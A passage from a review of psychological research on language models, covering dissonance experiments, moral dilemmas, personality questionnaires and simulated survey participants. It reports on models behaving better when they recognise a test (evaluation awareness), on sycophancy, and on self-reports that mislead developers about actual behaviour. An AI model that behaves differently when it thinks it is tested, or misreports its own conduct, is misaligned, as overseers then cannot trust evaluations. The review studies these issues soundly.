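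This could happen simply because a language model's answers depend on all the text in the conversation. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment 900 times. In some runs they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, and in others they said it could choose freely but one kind would be more useful. The ratings shifted about a third further when GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. Differences in essay quality didn't explain this, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4o had something that functions like a human self.

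In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey repeated the original experiment three times, but in some conditions they supplied the essay themselves. The ratings shifted in the same direction even when GPT-4o hadn't written the essay. This is strong evidence that the basic effect doesn't require dissonance, but it doesn't explain the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues didn't test. Lehr's team replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had only said GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and reported new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

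The evidence for the choice effect still comes from one model, one politician and apparently one wording per condition. Telling the model that it may choose also changes the text it works from. A better experiment would use dozens of topics and many phrasings of both the order and the choice. It would also include runs in which the model reads about the choice but someone else writes the essay. If the effect were as large in those runs, it would not depend on the model's own actions.

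The effect in humans is also in doubt. A replication with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories suggests that the essay-writing design may have deficiencies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Whichever side is right, a team that uses a model as a judge should start a new conversation for each verdict, because earlier text can change the rating.

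### Moral dilemmas across several models

*Human realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2026; abstract in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, 2026) compared models' decisions with people's in dilemmas like the trolley problem, where one person can be sacrificed to save five. The GPT model's decisions differed markedly from people's, so the researchers tried telling models which moral principles to apply.

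GPT-3.5 responded to such instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 chose the option with the best total outcome and practically ignored an instruction to follow moral duties instead. The reasoning model o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two approaches when told to. Among four models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most sensitive to instructions, and Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured the best total outcome.

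Researchers who tested only GPT-4 might have concluded that language models are utilitarian and can't be steered, but the results from o3-mini and Gemini contradict this. The trolley problem is also one of the most discussed examples in philosophy, so some answers may repeat arguments from the training data. A model's choice in a story doesn't show what it would do as an agent with access to real systems.

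### What the results say about the model

The same behaviour can come from different processes. Sohail and colleagues tried to identify the process by fitting several mathematical formulas for decision-making to the choices in the employee game, then simulating each group with the best-fitting formula. For people, the simulation reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. The same formula fitted GPT-5 best, but it predicted switching in 43% of rounds, and GPT-5 switched in 53%. For one version of DeepSeek, the best-fitting formula predicted work in 66% of rounds, but DeepSeek worked in 1.4%. Researchers should always run such a simulation, because the best-fitting formula can still predict behaviour badly.

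Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach of animal researchers, who try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and gather evidence from different kinds of test. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, however, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to dismissing models as "just" predictors of the next word, and argue that critics should say which ability is missing and show that models lack it. Both demands seem reasonable, because neither the way a model was trained nor a pass on one test settles what it can do.

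Failures are just as easy to misread. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on a 2020 paper by Firestone, which distinguished *performance* (what a person or machine does on a test) from *competence* (what it is able to do). For example, a tired mathematician who gets a sum wrong can still add. One change to the question showed that GPT-4's answers about the curtains were a failure of performance.

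An unfair comparison can also favour the model. In Sohail's games, the prompt listed the last ten rounds and set no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5's higher scores may therefore reflect better access to past rounds rather than better reasoning about opponents. Giving people the same list and more time would help separate these explanations.

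A term made for people, such as "bias" or "dissonance", is worth keeping if it predicts something new about the model. Bai and colleagues use "bias" only to describe behaviour, not its mechanism, and their word test did help predict biased decisions. "Dissonance" implies a riskier prediction, that ratings should shift because the model wrote the essay itself. The ratings also shifted when someone else had written it, so for now the term adds little to the plainer statement that earlier text affects later answers.

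## Giving personality and attitude questionnaires to language models

"Extraversion" is another term made for describing people, and psychologists have standard ways of checking whether a questionnaire measures it. Most questionnaire studies of language models use the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait. Almost any chatbot will produce these ratings, but it is much harder to find out whether they measure anything about the model.

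### How psychologists validate a questionnaire

A common first check is internal consistency, the degree to which answers to items about the same trait go together. The usual measure is *Cronbach's alpha*:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, the totals spread out more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.7 or more.

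The second check is factor structure. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many items. In a Big Five questionnaire, they should find five clusters, one for each trait. Reverse-worded items, such as "I am quiet" for extraversion, should fall in their trait's cluster with the opposite sign.

Psychologists then compare the questionnaire with other measures. Its extraversion score, for example, has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of extraversion, and *discriminant validity* if it correlates much less with measures of other traits. They also test whether scores predict behaviour, which is difficult even when the subjects are people. Correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues,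 2026).

Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance. In terms of probability, once the trait is known, the group makes no difference to the answer:

P(answer | trait, group) = P(answer | trait)

If a model disagrees with "I feel comfortable around people" because its developers trained it not to claim feelings, it will score as less extraverted than a person who chats in the same way.

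### A consistent score that means nothing

A model might give the same number for every item on a ten-item extraversion questionnaire, regardless of content, even though two of the items are reverse-worded. The number could still change with the prompt, so that the model answers all 3s under one prompt, all 4s under a second and all 5s under a third.

The researcher reverses the two reverse-worded items (6 minus the answer) and adds up the scores, getting totals of 30, 36 and 42. Each item has a variance of 1, so the item variances sum to 10, and the totals have a variance of 36. Alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/36), or 0.80. Most journals would accept that value, although the model has agreed equally with "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". If five of the ten items were reverse-worded, every total would be 30 and alpha would be impossible to calculate, so the researcher would notice the problem.

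People's answers to a questionnaire can also seem to measure a real trait when they don't. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias, Ponce and colleagues, 2020), 610 people rated statements about intelligence in which the made-up word "gavagai" replaced "intelligence". Answers to such items can have a clear structure and high internal consistency, perhaps partly because people give the word a meaning of their own, as 81% of these participants did.

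Sühr, Samadi and colleagues measured the tendency to agree in three models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). They reversed the scores on reverse-worded items, then subtracted the average of those scores from the average on normally worded items. A respondent who reads the items should score about 0, and one who always answers 5 would score 4. More than a million people averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

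Some clinical tests have built-in checks for unreliable answers. One is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a set of 567 true-or-false statements. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave parts of the MMPI to language models. The checks flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" 96% of the time, and the researchers excluded it.

### The case for personality scores

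In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) put 18 models through most of the checks that psychologists use. To get enough variation to analyse, they had each model complete two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests under 1,250 combinations of a short biography, a question wording and an answer format.

Training made the biggest difference. In base models the two questionnaires hardly agreed, with an average correlation between matching traits of 0.05 for PaLM 62B and 0.00 for Llama 2 70B. The correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for the largest instruction-trained version of PaLM. In both of these models, matching traits also correlated far more strongly than non-matching ones. Personality scores also correlated with scores on other tests much as they do in people. For example, prompts that made a large model score higher on agreeableness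 also made it score lower on aggression.

Serapio-García and colleagues could also steer the scores by describing the model with adjectives such as "talkative", at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of 12 models, the average correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80. The steering also changed the social media posts that the best models wrote. The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the claim of reliable and valid measurement to some models under specific prompting configurations.

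This is good evidence that large models can answer a long questionnaire coherently in an assigned role, but weaker evidence that a model has a personality of its own, because the variation came from the prompts. A high alpha here means that GPT-4o answered consistently within each prompt, and doesn't establish that the questionnaire can distinguish GPT-4o from Llama. The 11 related tests were also questionnaires, so a model could pass them because its training text taught it that agreeable people call themselves peaceful, even if it behaves neither agreeably nor peacefully.

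A method for making a model's answers vary between runs can also make the answers within each run consistent. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models a survey about Amazon's product recommendations. They chose the first answer at random, then showed the model all its earlier answers before each new question. The responses generally met the researchers' validity criteria. But a model whose random first answer is 7 may keep giving high ratings because 7s are already in the prompt. Running the same procedure on items about a meaningless word, such as "gavagai", would show how much consistency the procedure produces by itself.

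### Looking for the five factors

Sühr and colleagues made factor structure their main test, whereas Serapio-García's team had treated it as a side issue. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different characters. None of the models' answers formed the five clean clusters that people's answers do. Alpha was still between 0.70 and 0.94, which would normally pass as reliable. But alpha can be interpreted this way only if the items for a trait share one underlying dimension, and here they didn't.

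The CFI, a common index of how well a factor model fits, should be at least 0.95. For the five-factor model, it was between 0.24 and 0.58 in the language models' data. It was only 0.71 in human data from a similar questionnaire, so poor fit alone isn't unique to language models. The human data came close to an acceptable fit once the analysis allowed for subscales and a general tendency to agree. The software couldn't find a solution for that version with the language models' data, though having only 100 completed questionnaires for 60 items may have contributed.

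The results are evidence against measurement invariance in those three models, and someone should repeat the test on current ones. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to develop tests specific to AI, gives two possible explanations when invariance fails. Either the personality test is flawed, or personality works differently in language models, if it exists there at all.

### Whether models do what they say

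In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, and then tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model was told that some of the 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In a sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, was shown a user's opposing opinion, and could then change its answer.

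About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. Personas do affect some behaviour, since they changed the social media posts in Serapio-García's study. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, also report effects on benchmark results.

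The traits may have been too broad, since broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, therefore asked about the behaviour itself. Instead of using a Big Five item such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", they asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

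They tested 11 models, each under about 54 combinations of settings and wording, and correlated what the model said with what it did. In some runs the questions and the task were in the same conversation, and in others the model did the task in a new one:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (consistent confidence in factual answers) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
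| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores showed no predictive value even in the same conversation. Only 3 of their 88 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

Results from separate conversations matter more to a developer who wants to question a model before release to predict what it will do later. For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared in separate conversations, probably because the questions had been influencing the behaviour. Models tended to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable but didn't restore the link in any of the other nine.

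In the implicit-bias results, the more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers tended to be. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreeing with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the theory can explain a correlation in either direction, so it is easy to confirm. A developer who trusted the models' stated intentions would be misled.

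### Answering to look good

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* compares GPT-5's average Big Five scores with those of people. GPT-5 scored 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness, against a human average of 3.55, and 2.11 for neuroticism, against 3.04. If human scores follow a normal curve, GPT-5's conscientiousness score is higher than that of about 94% of people. The scores might be accurate, since developers train assistants to be careful and calm. They might also reflect *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

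In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024), Salecha and colleagues tested for this bias by varying how many questions a model saw at once, since a longer list is easier to recognise as a personality test. With more questions, the answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports that social desirability bias has appeared in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and was stronger in newer models.

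One plausible explanation is that the model recognises the test, but a longer list also gives it more text to be consistent with. A stricter experiment would show one item at a time and vary only whether the prompt calls it part of a personality test. Even if recognition is the cause, the model may have learned from human text how people usually answer such tests, and need not intend to deceive anyone.

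Safety testers face the same problem with *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate how well it will behave elsewhere. Personality questionnaires are especially easy to recognise because their items are public and the prompt often makes clear what they are. A low score on a questionnaire about sadism or manipulation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

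### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) studied how models' answers differ. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, one item at a time, on subjects including personality, anxiety, empathy, values and prejudice. They reduced each model's answers on each questionnaire to one score and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores on which the models differ most.

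The first component explained 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second explained 12.0%. In random data of the same size, the first would explain about 8%. Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 correlated more strongly than 0.5 with the first component, although their designers meant them to measure many different things.

The researchers call it the *Pinocchio dimension*. They think it partly reflects how readily a model claims inner experience. One item, "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", correlated with it at 0.82. A model may disagree with this item because it is describing a calm temperament, or because it doesn't claim to have emotions. Either way, its answer counts as good emotional control.

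Two checks support this reading. In the first, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, and the models disagreed with each other less on many items. A score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the Pinocchio dimension. In the second, three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis rated the content of 300 items. Items about inner life tended to have higher correlations with the dimension, and socially desirable items had lower ones. Social desirability was the stronger predictor, but all six rated properties together explained only 22% of the differences between items.

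Models from the same company can score very differently on this dimension. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of any model, −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that post-training creates the dimension by making models agreeable while discouraging them from posing as human. They admit that such large differences within one company make it doubtful that developers are aiming for a particular position on it. Comparing saved versions of an open model from different stages of training could test whether post-training creates the dimension.

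The study has no human comparison group, so it is unclear how unusual 47.1% is. People's answers to different questionnaires also correlate, for instance because distressed people report many kinds of problems. The 47.1% figure also describes one summary score per questionnaire, not the individual answers. One of the 45 questionnaires was the "gavagai" scale. By the paper's rough measure, that scale's main factor accounted for 28% of the variation in its items, nearly the same as for a genuine questionnaire on emotion regulation.

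### The same questionnaire in two languages

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. The answers were repeatable enough that a classifier could identify which model had produced a set of answers about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. When the classifier was trained on one language and tested on the other, its accuracy was still as high as 78%.

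Repeatable results alone don't show that a model has a personality trait. The main runs also took place within about a week in April 2026, so they don't contradict an earlier paper, *Personality testing of large language models*, which found limited stability over time.

On average, models scored higher on loyalty, authority and dominance when tested in Chinese, and higher on fairness and agreeableness when tested in English. A researcher who found this difference between two groups of people would test for measurement invariance before interpreting it, because the translation could have changed what an item measures. Models' answers in the two languages may also draw on different training data.

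Even after five attempts, 13.3% of items had no usable answer (17.2% in English and 9.5% in Chinese). The share ranged from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models left more than a quarter of the emotional-stability items unanswered but nearly always answered items about dominance or sadism. Shao and colleagues calculated each trait score from the remaining answers, so two models' scores for the same trait may be based on different questions. They also reported the unanswered share separately, a practice worth copying. The pattern of missing answers was enough to identify the model at least two thirds of the time.

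### Whose personality it is

A person who fills in a questionnaire is plainly one individual. With a language model, the individual could be the trained network, a persona that the network is playing, or a single conversation. The studies above made different choices, which affects what their statistics mean:

| Study | One respondent is | A consistent result means |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | One model with one biography and wording | The model keeps to its role across items |
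| Plisiecki and colleagues | One model | Models differ from each other in a regular way |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | One model under one combination of settings | Stated intentions and behaviour vary together within that model |

A team should choose a design based on the decision it has to make. A company deciding which model to buy needs to know how the models differ. A company that has already written a customer service persona needs to know whether it lasts through a long conversation, which none of these three designs tests.

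A score also needs a population for comparison. Vasiliuk and colleagues found human norms for the MMPI unsuitable, because models' averages were so different, so they used the answers of 41 language models:

T = 50 + 10 × (score − average) / standard deviation

A T-score of 70 for depression therefore means two standard deviations above the average for those models, most of which were answering in assigned roles. A clinician would mean something different by the same score, and it would change if the researchers added newer models to the comparison.

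The last difficulty is knowing what behaviour a trait would cause in a model. An extraverted person seeks out company, but a chatbot answers whoever writes to it. In Li's survey, the models rated how likely they were to keep buying from Amazon, but they weren't buying anything, so no behaviour could have proved their answers wrong.

### What transfers better

Psychometric methods work better on tests of ability, where a right answer doesn't depend on how the model describes itself. *Item response theory*, which many large school examinations use, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. One common version is:

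P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. With a = 2 and b = 1, a model of ability 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly, and one of ability 2 has an 88% chance.

This helps a team repair a benchmark. A question that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones (negative *a*) may have an error in the answer key. A question that a model has a 98% chance of getting right provides about a thirteenth as much information about the model's ability as a question with the same *a* that it has a 50% chance of getting right. If two models have the same estimated ability but one does much better on a few particular questions, contamination is a possible cause. Psychometricians call this pattern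 *differential item functioning*, a failure of measurement invariance at the level of a single question.

The formula assumes that one ability explains all the answers, which is doubtful for a benchmark that mixes law with arithmetic. Estimating a and b well also requires many models, and closely related models add little information.

Validity checks apply to benchmarks too. Scores on a new honesty benchmark should correlate much more with scores on other honesty tests than with scores on general knowledge tests. If the benchmark ranks models almost exactly as a mathematics test does, it is probably measuring capability. Its scores should also predict behaviour outside the benchmark, such as how often a model falsely tells users that it has finished a task.

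For traits, researchers can build the scale from behaviour. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) wrote short scenarios in which the respondent makes a decision, such as how to divide points, and explains it. They kept a scenario only if people's behaviour in it correlated with their own answers on a Big Five questionnaire. After three rounds of rewriting, they had 11 scenarios, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. These are probably overestimates, because the team selected scenarios whose correlations were statistically significant in samples of 47 or 94 people.

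They then measured the average squared gap between self-reported traits and behaviour on a five-point scale. It was 0.445 for people and 1.541 for the largest Qwen3 model, which means a typical gap of about 1.2 points for that model. The smallest Qwen3 model scored lower than people, at 0.189, but only because its self-reports and behaviour both stayed near the midpoint. The method assumes that a scenario that reveals a trait in people reveals the same trait in a model, so it does not solve the problem of invariance.

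A team can avoid that assumption by starting from a behaviour it cares about, such as giving way under pressure. It could write 200 disputes in which a user contests the model's answer. The user should be right in half of them, which, like reverse-worded items, exposes a model that always gives way or never does. The team would run each dispute in a separate conversation, in several wordings and languages, and check whether scores on half the disputes predict scores on the other half. Then it would test whether the score predicts behaviour in real work, such as how often the model drops a correct objection when reviewing code. If it doesn't, the team should describe the score as a result on these 200 disputes rather than name it after a trait.

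## Using language models in place of human participants

Researchers who use a model as a simulated participant want it to answer as somebody else would, so they have to check its answers against those of real people. Simulated participants are attractive partly because they are cheap. In two tests described in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), each one cost between 0.5 and 1.4 cents.

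### Starting from a demographic profile

The easiest method is to describe a person in the prompt. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of respondents to a large American election survey, including their age, race, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how each respondent had voted for president. The simulated votes correlated with the respondents' reported votes at 0.90 or higher in each of three elections.

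Presidential votes are among the easiest answers to predict, because knowing a person's party is nearly enough. Demographic profiles work much less well on a wider range of questions.

### Starting from an interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers gave a model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person. They have since redone the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5:

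| Source of the prediction | GSS answers right |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using the demographic profile was hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview added nine points, and most of that gain remained when the researchers deleted 80% of the transcript.

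Many papers divide a simulation's accuracy by how often people give the same answers when asked again. For example, in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulations built from over 500 answers per person were right 71.7% of the time, or about 87.7% of the human rate. Such percentages can sound better than they are, because in Park's data, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by this measure.

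The rate at which people repeat their own answers isn't a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy either. Someone who answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise will give the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

The interviews didn't help predict behaviour. In five economic games with real money, no prompted simulation predicted people's choices meaningfully better than the average choice did. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) mentions a study with a conflicting result, where extensive survey data made simulations no more accurate than demographics alone. Something similar may explain that result. An interview about someone's life and opinions helps predict their other opinions, but it may help little in predicting what they would buy or how they would play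 a game.

### Training a model on experiments

The most laborious method is to train a model on what people did in past experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on these choices and called the resulting model *Centaur*.

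They scored Centaur on people it hadn't seen in training. At each step it read everything a person had done so far and gave a probability for each possible next choice. The score was the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better:

score = average of −ln(probability given to the choice the person made)

Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64% (a score of 0.44), compared with 56% (0.58) for Llama without this training and 57% (0.56) for specialised cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it also beat them on versions of known tasks with a new story or an extra option.

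Centaur was less successful on logical reasoning, a subject left out of its training. It scored 1.65 on questions based on a law school admission test, and Llama scored 1.92. If the questions had five options, as that test's questions usually do, giving each option a 20% chance would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) shows this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swap after 50 plays. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts most of a player's choices, because people rarely switch. But a simulated player that used the rule to repeat its own choices might never switch.

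When Centaur played this game alone, it responded weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that had stopped paying. Llama adapted better despite predicting less accurately. The comparison player was a standard learning model, not a person. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made many more errors than people.

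The two teams disagree about how Centaur plays a game in which people explore an unfamiliar slot machine more when they have more plays left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of plays left did not affect Centaur's exploration. They used different measures, so someone should apply both to the same runs.

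In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models, and they concluded that it relied on statistical cues instead of understanding the task. However, the transcripts showed people pressing other keys, so a good predictor should have ignored the order. Centaur also predicted choices better with the real instructions. Their concern is still reasonable for new experiments, because a researcher who changes only the instructions needs a simulator that responds to them.

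According to Science (2025), other critics pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person could and respond with superhuman reaction times. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that it models behaviour without cognition. This objection matters more to someone looking for a theory of the mind than to someone who only wants to try out an experiment.

### Predicting the results of experiments

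A simulation can be wrong about individuals and still predict which treatment works. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the role of many different Americans in 70 survey experiments, then compared its average answers between conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation remained high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the whole result. The economist Steve Bickley reports that a version of the study has since appeared in *Nature*.

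However, GPT-4 systematically predicted effects that were too large. The correlation of 0.85 doesn't reflect this, because multiplying every prediction by five wouldn't change it. Correlations were also lower in megastudies, which test the effects of many treatments on the same outcome. GPT-4 may therefore be better at telling experiments with large effects from those with small ones than at picking the best of several similar messages.

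Later studies give a similar picture:

- **Economic field experiments:** a review, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), describes a study in which models predicted many outcomes but had blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms.
- **Operations management:** in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), one of the best models reproduced seven of nine laboratory experiments. Experiments in which several people interact were the hardest.
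- **A model trained on 210 social science experiments:** Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, found its predictions 26% closer to the spread of human answers than the original model's in studies it hadn't seen.

The strongest warning comes from Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. Three small models predicted individual answers nearly as well as ordinary regressions did, but the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage because they could learn from human data, but the study still shows that models can give realistic answers while estimating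 effects poorly.

### How simulated samples go wrong

Simulated participants tend to give answers that are too alike. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as survey respondents and rate their feelings towards social groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to those of real respondents, but the ratings varied too little. Nearly half of the relationships between personal characteristics and ratings differed significantly from those in the real data, and about a third of these ran in the opposite direction.

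Even with newer models, simulated answers vary less than real ones, though richer information about the people being simulated narrows the gap. In the study by Park and colleagues, answers simulated from demographics had 70% of the real standard deviation, and those simulated from interviews and surveys had 87%. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025), nearly all the advanced methods tested failed to match the spread of people's choices in a simple game about requesting money.

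Simulations also make members of a group too similar to each other. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers were less varied than those of real group members, and often resembled what outsiders imagined the group would say. Wang's team blames the training data, since most text doesn't state who wrote it, and much of what is written about a group comes from people outside it. These errors are particularly harmful when researchers use simulations in place of minorities they found hard to recruit.

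Bisbee's team found that small changes in wording can also change the results, and they got different results when they reran the same prompt three months later. A team can check for sensitivity to wording by asking the same simulated people reworded questions, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) does, whereas repeating an identical prompt would miss it.

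The researcher's own settings can matter even more. Li and Ji chose between two ways of prompting by checking which better matched individual answers in the control group, as a team without experimental results would have to do. The check favoured showing the model answers from similar respondents, but this made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the model to reason from a psychological theory improved eight of nine estimates, but the check didn't consistently favour that method.

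Aher, Arriaga and Kalai warned in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023) that contamination is also a problem for simulations of published studies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) guards against contamination by building its questions from preregistrations and checking when the results became public. Only 39 of 100 candidate papers met its requirements.

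The training that makes a model a useful assistant also seems to make it worse at imitating people. Using data from 208,021 participants, the Centaur group (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The difference averaged only 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Adding participants' age, education and similar details made almost no difference.

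By contrast, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* found that training models to follow instructions helped them reproduce experiments. Both results could be right, because a model may predict the direction of an effect correctly but individual choices less well. Extra training doesn't always make predictions of individual choices worse, since Centaur also had extra training and predicted people better afterwards, even on new tasks. A team that can run an open model should try both the base version and the assistant.

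### Correcting simulations with real answers

A team can combine many simulated participants with a few real ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* recommends treating the simulated answers as extra measurements instead of as substitutes for human answers. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Suppose a team wants to know how many adults would let an AI approve prescriptions. It has profiles of 5,200 randomly chosen people and can afford to survey 200 of them, also chosen at random. It simulates all 5,200. Of the 5,000 people it didn't survey, 62% agree in the simulation. Of the 200 it did survey, 54% agree, but 60% of their simulated counterparts do. The simulation is 6 points too high where the team can check it, so the team corrects the larger figure by that amount:

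62% + (54% − 60%) = 56%

The simulation doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. The method assumes only that its average error among the 200 is the same, apart from chance, as among everyone else. Random selection justifies that assumption, and several things can break it:

- **Some people don't answer.** Suppose only half of the population would respond to the survey. If the simulation is 6 points too high for them and 12 points too high for the rest, the true error is 9 points and the right answer is 53%.
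- **The team adjusts its prompt using the same 200 people.** The simulation will then fit them better than it fits anyone else, and the correction will be too small.
- **The question, the model or the date changes.** An error measured on one question says little about the error on another.
- **The real answers aren't real.** If some of the 200 are bots or ask a chatbot, the correction moves the estimate towards the model's opinion.

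An average correction doesn't fix every subgroup either. Estimates for older people need real answers from older people.

How much the simulation helps depends on how well it predicts individuals. The calculation above can also be written as 54% + (62% − 60%), which is the human result plus an adjustment. The team can shrink the adjustment by a factor λ:

estimate = 54% + λ × (62% − 60%)

With λ = 1 the answer is 56%, and with λ = 0 the team ignores the simulation. The best λ is higher when simulated answers track people's answers more closely. For this example, the approximate 95% margins of error are:

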